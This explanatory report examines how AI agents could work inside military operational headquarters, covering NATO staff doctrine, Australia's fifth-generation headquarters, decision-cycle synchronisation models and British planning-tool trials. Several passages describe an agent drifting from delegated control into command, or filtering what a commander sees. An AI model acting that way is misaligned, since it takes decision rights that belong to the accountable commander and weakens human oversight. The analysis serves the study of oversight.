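# Where autonomy should sit inside a military headquarters: command and control with human and AI staff

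## How an operational headquarters decides, and what AI agents change

An operational-level headquarters is the organisation a military commander uses to plan and run a campaign. It sits between the leaders who set the aims of a war and the ships, brigades and air squadrons that fight it. Its officers, called the staff, gather information, draft plans and coordinate forces on the commander's behalf. Over the past decade, armed forces and researchers have designed headquarters in which AI agents do part of this work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes one example, Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Deciding which parts of this work software can do requires some knowledge of how a headquarters makes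 decisions without it.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out three levels of command. At the strategic level, the alliance's supreme headquarters in Europe turns political direction into military tasks. At the operational level, joint force commands ("joint" means from more than one service) turn those tasks into campaigns and major operations within a theatre. At the tactical level, subordinate headquarters write the plans for their own land, sea or air forces.

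An operational headquarters keeps planning after the fighting starts. Turner, Leggatt and colleagues point out in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that managing an operation is also planning, but over shorter periods and usually by adapting an existing plan. Operational planners typically face less time pressure than tactical ones. Their difficulty is complexity, which comes from ambiguous information, sudden changes in the situation, and many allies, enemies and bystanders with different aims.

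### How the staff divides the work

Most joint staffs consist of numbered branches, prefixed J for "joint". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) lists J1 for personnel, J2 for intelligence, J3 for operations, J4 for logistics, J5 for plans and J6 for communications. Larger headquarters add training (J7), budget (J8), civil-military cooperation (J9) and strategic communications (J10). A chief of staff coordinates the branches, and a legal and a political adviser usually advise the commander directly.

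Three of these branches matter most for the decisions an AI agent might affect. J2 describes the enemy and the surroundings and estimates what each actor will do next. J5 prepares plans for future operations. J3 runs the current operation by issuing orders, monitoring their results and coordinating the forces that carry them out.

Almost no serious question falls within a single branch, so the staff also meets in groups drawn from several branches. Working groups produce analysis, while boards obtain guidance or a decision from the commander or a senior deputy. The chief of staff arranges these meetings in a repeating schedule called the battle rhythm. The commander's main meeting is the joint coordination board, which sets priorities and resolves conflicts among the land, sea and air components.

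### From a mission to an order

Planning follows a fixed sequence. The staff begins with mission analysis, working out what the higher command wants, what limits apply and what the situation allows. It then develops several courses of action, each a candidate plan for the same mission. Officers wargame these by playing out the enemy's likely responses, then compare the results and risks. The commander chooses one and adds guidance. J5 writes up the chosen course as a concept and then as a full operation plan, which becomes an order when the commander puts it into effect.

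The staff starts revising the plan almost at once. J3 takes it over, the staff measures progress against the objectives, and an assessment board recommends changes to the commander. In NATO's account, planning never ends because the enemy keeps reacting to the plan.

The commander relies heavily on what the staff brings forward, and the doctrine includes some safeguards against this dependence. A commander can form a "red team" to attack the logic of a plan, or bring in an outside dissenter when members of a close-knit planning team start agreeing too easily. The commander also sets a short list of critical information requirements, the facts on which the major expected decisions will depend. Staff officers may propose items, but under NATO's rules only the commander can approve them.

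### Command, control and the acceptance of risk

In command and control (C2), command means setting intent and exercising authority over forces, while control means adjusting what those forces do as events unfold. NATO calls command "an intrinsically deliberate, human activity" and ties it to the personal responsibility of one commander, but expects the staff to carry out much of the control. Richard and colleagues separate command from control in a similar way but leave open who, or what, performs each, so an observer using their definitions can record that software is doing part of the control before anyone has settled whether doctrine permits it. *Command and Control in the Future* (Ellis, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) adopts the broader British understanding of C2 as a "socio-technical system" of people and technology that designs and executes joint action.

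These positions are compatible, since NATO's concerns who ought to command and the others concern how the work gets done. But they raise the question of how much control to give agents. Commanders already delegate control, so it is the natural place to introduce an agent.

Many headquarters decisions are risk-based. They require weighing how likely an event is against how much harm or gain it would bring, and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk. For example, an engineer can look up whether a bridge will bear a fuel truck, but whether to send the only fuel convoy over that bridge when the enemy may be watching it is a risk-based decision.

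NATO's procedure is to identify a risk, estimate its likelihood and impact, and then treat it. The staff can propose to avoid the risk, make it less likely, reduce its consequences or share it with another actor. Estimates can't determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on the commander's attitude to risk, meaning the amount and kind of risk the force may take in pursuit of its objectives. The risk owner has the authority to accept the remaining risk and is accountable for the result. If the risk is too large for one level of command, a higher level can decide to accept it.

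### One battery, two places to defend

Suppose a force has one long-range air-defence battery, which protects a port where ammunition and reinforcements come ashore. J2 notices enemy missile units moving into range of the airfield that most of the force's aircraft fly from. The headquarters must decide whether to move the battery to protect the airfield.

While the battery is on the road, it can defend neither the port nor the airfield, and once it reaches the airfield, the port is undefended. J2 estimates the likelihood of an attack on each site. J4 works out what supplies the force would lose if the port closed, and J3 works out how many sorties it would lose if the airfield were damaged. The staff drafts options: leave the battery where it is, move it tonight, or move it once the next ammunition ship has unloaded. At the joint coordination board, the air component's commander probably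 argues for the airfield and the land component's commander for the port. The commander picks an option and accepts its risk, or refers the matter upwards. J3 then issues a short order amending the existing one and watches for signs that the choice was wrong.

Whether moving the launchers is command or control depends on the guidance the commander has already given. If standing guidance gives the airfield priority whenever missiles threaten it, the move is control, and the commander may well have delegated it to an officer on watch in J3. If the guidance puts the port first, the same move overrides the commander's priorities and is an act of command. An agent with permission to "reallocate air defence as the situation requires" could therefore go from exercising control to exercising command while still sending the same type of order.

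### Why headquarters are under pressure to change

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of strategy and US Army reserve officer, argued in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that staffs have grown as war spread into the air, space and information, but that Napoleon would still recognise their basic structure. Each added officer helps less than the last because larger staffs need more coordination. Large command posts are also easy to find and hit. Jensen pointed to the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where static Russian headquarters became targets for massed artillery, missiles and drones. He argued that smaller staffs, with agents doing the routine work, would be faster and harder to destroy.

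Jensen had led a study of such staffs at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and his article is advocacy. He gives no figures for staff size or planning time, and the losses in Ukraine are stronger evidence of the danger to static command posts than of what agents would do about it. But NATO's own doctrine gives some support to his claim that headquarters are slow. An air component typically plans for 48 hours to direct 24 hours of flying. Briefings to outside organisations and coalition partners can grow until they become the commander's main activity, and the doctrine includes a reminder to leave unscheduled time for thinking.

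A simpler reason the software is spreading is that AI speeds up routine mental work, according to *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026). It absorbs guidance, reorganises complicated material and produces clear prose quickly. Denzel thinks this gives a false impression that planning itself has become easier, and warns of plausible plans that mislead. He sees willingness to say no as the scarce resource in a headquarters now.

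### Where an agent could act

An AI agent is software, now usually built on a large language model, that uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over several steps. An operator sets the objective but does not specify the procedure. In the general design that Richard and colleagues describe, a model interprets and reasons, while a control loop called an orchestrator breaks the task into parts and can hand some of them to other agents. Tools connect the system to databases, sensors and other command systems, and memory carries context between sessions. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, but exclude a chatbot that answers a single question and retains nothing.

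In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A headquarters can automate each function to a different extent. In the battery example, an agent could act at every step.

| Step | What the staff does | What an agent could do | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch both sites | J2, J3 and J4 collect reports on the enemy, the battery and the port | Query sensors, unit reports and logistics feeds unprompted | Acquiring information |
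| Judge the threat | J2 estimates where the enemy will strike | Rank the two sites by likelihood of attack | Analysing information |
| Test the consequences | Officers wargame the loss of the port or the airfield | Simulate many versions of each attack | Analysing information |
| Draft options | Planners write several courses of action | Generate options and discard weak ones | Selecting a decision |
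| Decide | The commander chooses and accepts the remaining risk | Recommend one option, or choose it | Selecting a decision |
| Issue the order | J3 writes and sends it | Draft the order, transmit it and book the route | Carrying it out |
| Check and revise | J3 compares events with the plan | Watch for changes and reopen the question | All four again |

The row for the decision itself covers a very large step, from recommending a move to making it. Software that can rank the options and transmit orders needs no new ability to take that step, and the difference is whether the order waits for a person.

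Human control over an automated system is usually described in terms of a "loop". A person is *in the loop* when an action takes effect only after that person approves it, and the point of approval is called an approval gate. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while that person supervises and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it.

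These labels fit single actions better than whole headquarters. In the battery case, the commander might be in the loop for the order to move, a J2 officer on the loop as the agent redirects a surveillance drone, and everybody out of the loop when the agent picks which of forty reports to read. Saying that a headquarters "keeps a human in the loop" therefore omits the most important detail, which is what actions must wait for a person's approval. An approval gate doesn't guarantee a real check either, because officers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Richard and colleagues warn that the presence of an operator does not by itself establish human oversight.

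### What shifts without a formal decision

Adding agents can change how a headquarters decides, even if the commander keeps every approval gate. Richard and colleagues describe this change using a scheme that Alberts and Hayes proposed in 2006, which places any arrangement for command and control along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights (who may decide what), the patterns of interaction (who communicates with whom, and how) and the distribution of information (who knows what). Agents can shift all three at once, often without anyone in the organisation choosing this. Richard and colleagues infer this from the properties of agents and have not observed it in a working staff, but the mechanisms are easy to follow in the battery case.

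When an agent chooses its own sources, some decision rights shift to it. Suppose the agent watching the two sites queries radar tracks and reports of missile launchers, because those bear most directly on the threat, but never opens the port's shipping schedule. The commander sees an endangered airfield and a quiet port, and moves the battery the night before an ammunition ship docks. The agent had no authority over the battery, but by choosing what information the commander saw, it took over in practice some of the choice that NATO reserves for the commander, who alone may approve the critical information requirements. The risk procedure makes the omission worse, because a risk that nobody identifies at the start is left out of all later analysis.

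Intelligence officers have always read some reports and skipped others, and commanders live with it, so the agent's influence is not a new kind of influence. But a J2 officer works under a branch head who chairs a board that reviews and ranks collection requests, and colleagues can informally ask the officer why the shipping schedule is missing. An agent makes such choices continuously and in large numbers, and the board cannot review them unless someone designs a record of them.

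Staff interact differently when agents delegate to other agents. An orchestrator might ask one subagent to model supply and another to model the air threat, then merge their answers into a single recommendation. Previously, a J3 officer would have asked someone in J4 about supply, and that person might have mentioned that the cranes at the alternative port were broken. With an orchestrator, the two officers may never speak. The recommendation arrives sooner, but it leaves out anything J4 knew and had not entered in a database.

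An agent that retains context across shifts can fill the gaps left by a hurried handover, which is useful in a headquarters that works around the clock. It can also carry forward information that the incoming officer has never seen. If a planner told the agent three weeks ago to treat the port as a low priority, and the reason no longer applies, the instruction may still affect tonight's ranking of the two sites without the officer who reads the ranking knowing about it.

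## Australia's fifth-generation headquarters

At a command and control symposium in London in September 2016, Yi Yue, Alexander Kalloniatis and Elizabeth Kohn of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group proposed redesigning the operational headquarters on the assumption that AI agents would soon work in it. They predict in their abstract (ICCRTS-KSCO 2016, *Program for Thursday, September 8th*, 2016) that agents will spread through both the headquarters and the forces it commands, and that integrating them well may require "a complete alteration" of how a headquarters works.

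They called the result a fifth-generation headquarters. *Next Steps in the Fifth Generation Headquarters Concept* (Kalloniatis, 2018) later summarised the four generations before it. The first came from Napoleon's era and the second from the Prussian-German General Staff. The third added the operations rooms of the two world wars, and the fourth is the system of numbered J branches that NATO and the United States still use.

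The term "fifth-generation" comes from fighter aircraft such as the Joint Strike Fighter, which combine stealth, networking and computer-driven agility. A headquarters can't easily hide its building, so "stealth" came to mean controlling how visible it is in cyberspace. Noran and Bernus's *An Evolution-based Approach towards Next-Gen Defence HQ and Energy Strategy Integration* lists the other properties called for in the 2016 paper: organisational agility, advanced decision systems, fusion of information across networks, and versatility. The argument for these properties rests on two principles rather than on the analogy with a fighter, which doesn't show that a staff needs any of them.

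### Requisite variety and tailored awareness

The first principle is requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. A controller can handle a range of disturbances only if it has a wide enough range of responses. A headquarters that may have to run an evacuation one month and a missile defence the next therefore needs more than one way to organise itself. It might let each ship's captain decide during the evacuation but need one officer to direct every launcher during the missile defence.

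The British defence researchers Niven and Capewell (2023) use the same principle in *The Future of Command and Control* to argue that directive hierarchy can't keep up with increasingly complex military tasks. Kalloniatis draws a milder conclusion and keeps hierarchy as one form among several. The principle can't settle this disagreement because it sets a minimum number of responses but doesn't determine which response is right.

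The second principle is that a headquarters should be able to tailor the distribution of situation awareness (its members' grasp of what is happening). In a working team, no one person holds the whole picture, which is spread across people and equipment. Under the Australian design, the headquarters would adjust who knows what to suit each operation. It would shift decision rights and information on purpose, whereas agents can shift them without anyone choosing it, as in the battery example.

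Armed forces had hoped for something similar from the computer networks of the 1990s. Kalloniatis's slides for a 2018 talk, *Next Steps in the 5th Generation HQ Concept*, give several reasons why it didn't happen: officers guard their power, branches behave like tribes, old IT systems are mired in bureaucracy, and "Busy people don't pull" information from a network. The 2016 paper suggested that AI and data analytics might supply what networks alone had lacked. That seems plausible for busy officers, since an agent can bring them information they wouldn't have looked for, but it is less clear why an agent would make a branch head more willing to share power.

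### Rules for planners, patterns for operators

Someone at the 2016 symposium asked what the processes of such a headquarters would look like, and the authors had no answer. Two years later, Kalloniatis offered one. He divided AI into two kinds. Rule-based systems follow explicit logic, as the chess computer Deep Blue did when it searched through possible moves. Pattern-finding systems learn statistical regularities from large amounts of data. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, though he acknowledged that it also used rule-based search.

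He then matched these to two accounts of human thinking. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. Gary Klein, who studied experts under pressure, found that they recognise a situation as resembling earlier ones and act without comparing every option. J5 has time for formal planning, but J3 usually doesn't, and studies suggest that commanders and staff rely instead on the kind of recognition Klein described, even though doctrine manuals still prescribe a shortened planning process. Kalloniatis calls this the two-systems model.

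| | J5 (plans) | J3 (current operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual thinking | Slow and deliberate | Fast, from experience |
| Main kind of AI | Rule-based | Pattern-finding |
| What it would draw on | Personnel rules, geography, logistics, legislation | Enemy behaviour, weather, network outages, battle data |
| Use for the other kind | Testing a plan's assumptions against real data | Applying the rules of engagement |

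This design fits AI to existing branches, unlike later designs that reorganise the staff around agents. Kalloniatis thought earlier planning software had failed partly because its developers built it around doctrine instead of practice, so he started from how officers work.

Kalloniatis also wanted to keep the two kinds of AI, pattern-finding and rule-based, apart at first because they fail differently. A Google chatbot from 2015, a pattern-finder, could add two and two, but when asked for ten minus two it answered "seventy-two". He attributed this to the sum being a common phrase and the subtraction a rare one. Pattern-finders may also go wrong when circumstances change, while rule-based systems miss what experienced officers know but can't put into words.

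The danger from changing circumstances applies directly to his plan for J3. Kahneman and Klein agreed in 2009 that people develop skilled intuition only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and they get enough practice. Weather meets those conditions much better than an enemy who is trying to be unpredictable. A pattern-finder in J3 would be most reliable for storms and network outages, and least reliable for predicting where the enemy will strike next, which is the question in the battery case.

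Kalloniatis writes that if AI fulfils its promise, technology will absorb every function outside plans (J5) and operations (J3), including intelligence (J2) and logistics (J4), "with minimal human oversight". This is the paper's boldest claim and the one it argues for least. The commander's choice depends on estimates from J2 and J4, so people could keep every decision in J3 and J5 and still have little idea how the software had framed it.

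### An objection, and the plan as an application

Early readers thought the analogy might support the opposite arrangement. They reasoned that J3 officers rely on patterns only because they are short of time, and J5 officers deliberate only because they have more of it. If so, AI should supply what each branch lacks. J3 would get rule-based systems to catch what hurried officers overlook, and J5 would get pattern-finding systems to test its plans against messy data.

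In reply, Kalloniatis proposed making the plan an application, the "Plan-as-an-App", which J5 and J3 would both build and use for the whole operation. Currently, J5 writes the plan as a document and J3 inherits it. In his slides, J5 enters the logic of the force's own plan, J3 enters the force's current situation, and J2 enters both for the enemy. The application would also connect to wargaming and logistics tools, and draft orders and briefings.

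In the battery case, J5 would enter the rule that the port has priority until the ammunition ship has unloaded, and the reason for it. A J3 officer who wanted to move the launchers at two in the morning could then see which priority the move would break and ask why it existed. This seems better than searching a long document. It also largely concedes the objection, because it gives the hurried officer the planners' logic, as the critics had wanted. The 2018 paper describes no working version.

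The proposal doesn't specify who may decide what. Kalloniatis labels one input "intent" instead of "commander's intent" because he wants ideas to come from below as well as above. He doesn't say who may change that input or who owns the risk, and he doesn't require approval before a change in the application carries through to the order the application drafts. Without that approval, a J3 officer's routine update could alter the plan's priorities and reach a missile battery as an order before the commander had considered it.

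### What language models do to the distinction

In 2018, Kalloniatis set language software aside as only a way for people to talk to other systems. Agents built on language models have since made his two categories hard to apply. A language model learns from patterns in text, which would place it in J3, but it can also do J5's kind of work, such as going through a regulation clause by clause or writing and running a program. The chatbot's arithmetic mistake is not evidence of what current models can do. With the tools that Richard and colleagues describe, one agent in any branch can combine learned patterns with explicit rules.

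A narrower distinction still holds between a rule that software enforces and one that a model is asked to follow. Suppose the plan forbids moving the battery while the ammunition ship is unloading. A conventional program can block every order that breaks the rule, as long as the ship's recorded status is correct. A language model with the same rule in its instructions will probably follow it, but may misinterpret an unusual case or produce a rationale for an exception. It can also detect events the rule's author didn't foresee, such as a second ship arriving early. This suggests choosing the kind of AI by what happens if a rule fails, rather than by branch.

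Language models also make the Plan-as-an-App much easier to build. A planner can write the intent in ordinary prose and have an agent turn it into rules, though someone then has to check that the rules match the intent.

### Coupled decision cycles

Kalloniatis's other line of work concerns speed. It starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a description of decision-making by the US Air Force officer John Boyd, who argued that the side that cycles faster gains an advantage. Kalloniatis treats each member of a staff as going round such a loop and asks when they stay in step. He borrows an equation that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto devised for oscillators that influence one another. Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith (2023), in *Calibrating Coupling for Collaboration with Kuramoto*, apply it to teams. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it reads:

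$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_{j \neq i} k_{ij} \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is member i's position in the decision cycle, and the left-hand side is how fast it changes. The natural speed ω<sub>i</sub> is how fast that member would decide alone. The coupling k<sub>ij</sub> is how strongly member i responds to member j, and it is 0 if the two don't communicate. The sine term slows a member who is ahead of the others and speeds up one who is behind.

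Take an officer who naturally completes one cycle a day and an agent that completes five, with a coupling of K/2 on each. Let φ be the agent's lead over the officer, as an angle that runs through 360 degrees in each cycle. With speeds and K in cycles a day:

$$\text{officer's speed} = 1 + \frac{K}{2}\sin\varphi \qquad \text{agent's speed} = 5 - \frac{K}{2}\sin\varphi$$

The agent's lead grows at a rate equal to its speed minus the officer's, which is 4 − K sin φ. The two lock together when the lead stops changing, which requires sin φ = 4/K. A sine can't exceed 1, so they can lock only if K is at least 4. The two speeds add up to 6 because the coupling terms cancel, so once locked, each runs at 3 cycles a day.

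At K = 4 the agent stays two hours, or a quarter of a cycle, ahead of the officer. At K = 8 its lead shrinks to 40 minutes. At K = 3 their cycles never lock. The agent averages about 4.3 cycles a day and the officer 1.7, so the agent keeps lapping the officer and working from out-of-date decisions.

### What this implies for mixed teams

Locking changes the officer's job more than the agent's. The agent slows from five cycles a day to three, while the officer must decide every eight hours instead of every 24. The problem gets worse with a faster agent. If the agent naturally runs at 101 cycles a day, K must be at least 100 for the pair to lock, and they would lock at 51 cycles a day, or one decision every 28 minutes. An officer who needs a day to think cannot do that properly. The officer would probably start accepting the agent's output unread, which is automation bias, and the pair would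 still count as synchronised in the model.

*Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) explains that larger groups with two-way links also settle at the average of their natural speeds if the coupling is strong enough. One agent at 5 cycles and nine officers at 1 would run at 1.4. This fits Kalloniatis's claim that a mixed staff can run faster than its people could alone, but slower than its fastest AI.

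If the officer must make a full decision before approving each of the agent's orders, the averaging no longer applies and the pair produces one order a day, however fast the agent is. The headquarters then has to accept the officer's pace, shorten the review, or issue some orders without it.

In *Modelling distributed decision-making in Command and Control using stochastic network synchronisation*, Kalloniatis, McLennan-Smith and Roberts (2020) also applied the model to a real staff, using data on who communicated with whom in a military headquarters during routine work and in a crisis. They tuned the coupling until the simulated staff stayed in step during routine work, then switched to the crisis network and added random jumps to represent decisions under stress. The simulated staff became more likely to fall out of step. In undated slides on the same work, *Hybrid Human-Autonomous C2 systems*,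 Kalloniatis puts the probability at 13% and calls the validation "crude".

In the slides, Kalloniatis then adds AI to the shared documents and displays that staff consult, and to the most junior posts on the watch. Using both gave what he calls a "sweet spot". Faster documents helped, "but not too fast", and some imbalances between agents and people made the system unstable. He concluded that AI was no "universal panacea". The result depends on his assumption that AI agents are fast and steady while people are slow and prone to jumps. Language-model agents are fast, but they can give different answers to the same question, so they may be less steady than he assumed.

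The 13% figure also calls for some caution. Kalloniatis and McLennan-Smith later wrote that the earlier calibration had overlooked natural limits on the size of an organisation. A related version of the model had implied that a person could stay in step with any number of teammates, which they call "manifestly wrong". In their corrected version, the maximum size of a team that can stay in step is proportional to the coupling divided by the spread of natural speeds, so doubling the spread halves the maximum size. They studied human teams without supporting technology, so extending the result to agents is a guess, but it suggests that a very fast agent could make a team somewhat less cohesive.

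### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the quality of decisions. A staff whose members all move the battery to the wrong place at the same moment scores as well as one whose members all move it to the right place. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) makes the related criticism that earlier work of this kind treated synchronisation separately from the purpose of the decisions.

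Ahern and colleagues tried to give the cycles a purpose by linking them to a model of combat. In the model, a side's firepower is multiplied by how well its members are synchronised and by how far it is ahead of its enemy. A perfectly synchronised force has half its full effect when level with the enemy and all of it when a quarter of a cycle ahead. The model assumes that deciding sooner helps and ignores the quality of the decision, so its results can't be evidence that faster staffs win.

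The equation also doesn't represent authority, since it treats a commander like any other member of the network. Most versions keep the network fixed, although people under pressure start calling whoever they think can help. Kiely and Kalloniatis list the fixed network as a limitation in *Towards cross-validation of C2-harmonisation Hypotheses*.

An outside test by Dekker (2017), in *C2 and the Kuramoto Model*, gives the coupled-cycle model only indirect support. Dekker simulated eight infantry vehicles, with artillery support, trying to cross ground held by 40 enemy units. Networks that synchronised well in Kuramoto's equation also agreed better in the simulation on which vehicle was leading. Well-connected networks got an average of 5.46 vehicles across, against 4.42 for networks that a single break could split. But Dekker measured conflict between plans, and he states that his evidence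 doesn't apply to Kalloniatis's version, which measures position in a decision loop. He also insists that any such mapping needs testing. The coupled-cycle model is therefore best used to find where a mixed staff might fall out of sync, not to set how fast it should run.

### Integrated Operations Teams

Australia has put at least part of the concept into practice, as a way of organising staff. C2COE, NATO's centre of excellence for command and control, summarises an undated seminar in which Kalloniatis said Australia was already implementing the fifth-generation headquarters. Integrated Operations Teams each continuously plan, execute and review their own operation. In this design "the staff cognitively moves instead of the products", whereas in a fourth-generation headquarters the plan moves from one branch to the next.

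In the battery example, the people who gave the port priority would also be on hand when the missiles threatened the airfield. They would know why they chose the port without having to look up the reason in a document or an application. The teams therefore address the same handover problem as the Plan-as-an-App, without necessarily using any AI. They also undercut the two-systems model, which assigns rules to a separate J5 and patterns to a separate J3, because a team that both plans and executes needs both kinds of AI at different moments.

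C2COE reports two difficulties. Changing an established system of command and control is hard, and partner countries may have headquarters with different designs and procedures. Its summary includes no results and doesn't mention AI in the teams. Published measurements of the teams' performance are hard to find, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they plan faster or better than the branches did. Most of the case for the design also comes from Kalloniatis, who helped invent it and used the seminar to ask supporters to spread the idea. His employer, the Defence Science and Technology Group, places analysts inside Australia's joint headquarters, so it has good access to the staff but isn't an independent judge.

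Australia's more recent public statements concern accountability. Veñegas (2026), in *From hardware to algorithms*, introduces an August 2026 podcast in which the defence department's chief data officer and AI strategist discuss how autonomy is changing decision-making while commanders remain accountable for outcomes. That makes the commander the risk owner, which the 2018 paper left open. It doesn't show whether an Integrated Operations Team now includes an AI agent, or which of the agent's proposals would need the commander's approval.

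## Britain's human-agent planning team

British researchers began by building individual planning tools and watching people use them, whereas Australia's fifth-generation headquarters began as a theory of how to organise a whole staff. From 2021 to 2024 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, ran the Machine Speed Command and Control project. Companies including QinetiQ, a defence contractor, and Faculty AI, a software firm, carried out much of the work.

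The project's model for a future headquarters was the "human agent collective", in which officers and AI agents plan together using shared data. Sanchez's *Human augmentation by AI agents in C2* describes it as combining human insight with agents that work at machine speed. In a full version, the developing plan would be data that officers could read and agents could extend, much like Kalloniatis's Plan-as-an-App. Turner and colleagues tested two much more limited tools, each helping a pair of planners with one part of mission analysis.

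### Why planning is a hard case

Turner and colleagues call operational planning a "challenging case" for AI because so little of it follows a procedure. Planners have to make sense of a confusing situation, design a campaign and make decisions. They draw on experience and judgement that they can't fully put into words, which developers struggle to build into software. The researchers chose planning anyway, arguing that doing it better could give a force a decisive advantage.

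They also argue that accuracy is the wrong measure for most of it. There is no correct way to frame a campaign, only better and worse ways, and people can tell them apart only afterwards. The researchers therefore judged an agent's output by its usefulness, meaning whether it offered plausible insight or got planners thinking in a way that improved the plan.

Nobody had run an operational staff with agents before, so the team made it a rule for every tool that planners lead and agents support them. Each agent also had to explain its output and avoid giving planners more than they could take in.

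### From 65 concepts to working software

The team began with 65 concepts for changing how planners work. Some adapted current practice and others transformed it, and the team broadly expected larger changes to bring larger benefits. In discussions with Dstl and Defence Futures, the ministry's centre for concepts and doctrine, the team cut the list to eight. They judged the concepts on their likely benefits because no working versions existed yet.

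The team then turned each concept into several designs that divided the work between planners and agents. To try out ideas before writing the software, researchers used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person plays the machine. Attfield, Leggatt and colleagues describe two such tests in *Assessing novel C2 socio-technical AI enabled planning concepts*. In one, planners explored ready-made displays about a scenario that the team had written with ChatGPT. In the other, planners spent two hours working out the main source of an actor's power while researchers, playing an agent called Hey Socrates, typed questions to make the planners reflect on their reasoning.

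The method suited Hey Socrates better, because a person can imitate a conversation more easily than an interactive diagram. A fair test of a tool that draws diagrams needed working software. Attfield and colleagues warn that the method could bias designers towards agents that talk like people, although staff do much of their work through shared documents and displays.

### The Stakeholder Mapper

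The first working tool came from a concept called Auto-Piggery, named after the "pig diagram" of systems thinking, in which a child sees a pig as a pet, a vet sees a patient and a farmer sees income. The people affected by a military operation also see it differently. If a force plans to bomb a port, enemy supply officers and local dockworkers will react for different reasons, and a planner who overlooks either group may be surprised by its reaction.

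The Stakeholder Mapper combined a large language model with a document search. The software first looked for relevant passages in a small set of documents, then gave them to the model along with the question. This makes invented answers less likely, and it let planners see the passages behind each answer. A second agent, Tinman, carried messages between the planners and the tool. The work went as follows:

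1. The planners discussed the mission with each other, as they would without any AI.
2. They asked aloud for a diagram about a "critical issue", meaning an event that others might react to, such as an election or the force's own intervention. In another version, Tinman proposed an issue based on their conversation, and they could accept, change or reject it.
3. Tinman passed the issue to the Stakeholder Mapper, which identified the people and organisations concerned and described what each had at stake.
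4. The planners went back to their discussion for the 10 to 15 minutes this took, until Tinman alerted them.
5. They explored the diagram, the written descriptions or the source passages for as long as they wanted. They were free to ignore all of it, and they decided when the analysis was finished.

Tinman was only partly working during the test, so researchers interpreted the spoken requests, suggested the critical issues and typed them into the tool. They were still doing the hardest part of Tinman's job, noticing which issue in a conversation is worth raising. That part would also give an agent the most influence over the staff, because it affects which questions they consider.

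Seeing the source passages helped planners understand where an answer came from and gain confidence in it, but a passage doesn't show that the model interpreted it correctly. In another strand of the project, Sanchez's team tested software that estimated an opponent's position and strategy in the computer game StarCraft II. Users trusted the versions with explanations more than the version without. Higher trust helps only if the output is reliable; otherwise, an explanation could add to automation bias.

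### Proposing decisive conditions

The second tool addressed a more creative step, in which planners move from analysing the situation to designing the campaign. They start by identifying a centre of gravity. NATO planners usually choose one for each main actor, but the British team wanted a single one that captured the crux of the whole problem, such as a key relationship. Planners then work out what the centre of gravity depends on and where it is vulnerable. From those vulnerabilities they derive decisive conditions, the changes that together should bring about the end state.

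In the Sicily campaign of 1943, for instance, planners might choose Italy's alliance with Germany as the centre of gravity. One vulnerability might be Italian leaders' doubts about German support. A decisive condition could be that those leaders no longer think the alliance is worth keeping.

The planners began by drafting conditions themselves. When they wanted help, they asked Tinman, again played partly by researchers, and it started the tool. The tool drew on historical documents and the team's earlier planning work to produce a long list of candidates, each with a title, a description and its source passages. It also checked the candidates against guidelines that the team had developed with expert planners. The planners then chose which conditions to take forward, and could again reject all of them.

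### What the planners gained and what it cost

Turner and colleagues tested the Stakeholder Mapper in January 2024 and the decisive-conditions tool in March. Two former operational planners, both members of the research team, took part, using the Allied invasion of Sicily as the scenario. Researchers watched them work and questioned them afterwards. The evidence is entirely qualitative, as the researchers did not score the resulting plans or measure time saved.

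The Stakeholder Mapper did better. It found stakeholders whom the planners had overlooked or never heard of, and saved them from searching through the documents. The diagram also prompted long discussions about what each actor might do.

The decisive-conditions tool produced some new and useful ideas and led the planners to question their own reasoning. But it also made extra work, because some candidate conditions seemed weak or irrelevant, and the planners spent time working out where they had come from and which were worth keeping. Turner and colleagues therefore call the reduction in workload "conditional". Without timings, nobody can tell whether the tool saved more work than it created.

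The cause was mostly missing data. The tool should have started from the vulnerabilities of the centre of gravity, but the team had recorded too little about them, so the tool worked mainly backwards from the end state. The planners found the results "too deductive". If the end state is Allied control of Sicily, for example, the tool will tend to propose that the Allies control Sicily's ports, which restates the goal without showing how to reach it. Some other candidates were too tactical, which the researchers attributed to the source documents.

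The missing reasoning was probably in the planners' conversations, and Turner and colleagues note in their slides that this kind of data isn't readily available. A headquarters that wanted such a tool would have to record its staff's debates as well as their conclusions, and officers might speak less freely if they were recorded.

The planners also trusted the decisive-conditions tool less than the Stakeholder Mapper. Turner and colleagues suggest this was because the decisive-conditions tool did a planner's job, so the planners compared its reasoning with their own, whereas the Stakeholder Mapper did work more like an analyst's.

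### How far the evidence goes

Turner and colleagues conclude that planners and agents together were more effective than either would have been alone, but the tests can't establish this because the researchers report no comparison with planners or an agent working alone. They meant the tests to gather qualitative evidence of benefits and to guide development before anyone had spent heavily on the software. For example, the tests revealed that the second tool lacked data on vulnerabilities.

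The planners had led a five-day planning exercise on the same invasion, which produced some of the tools' input. The researchers acknowledge that this made the planners good at spotting useful output but less dependent on the tools. Officers facing an unfamiliar crisis would need more help from the tools and be worse at judging their output. The historical scenario also gave the tools an unfair advantage, because the documents included later analysis of the invasion and the model's training data probably covered it. Some of the model's apparent foresight may therefore have come from accounts of what happened.

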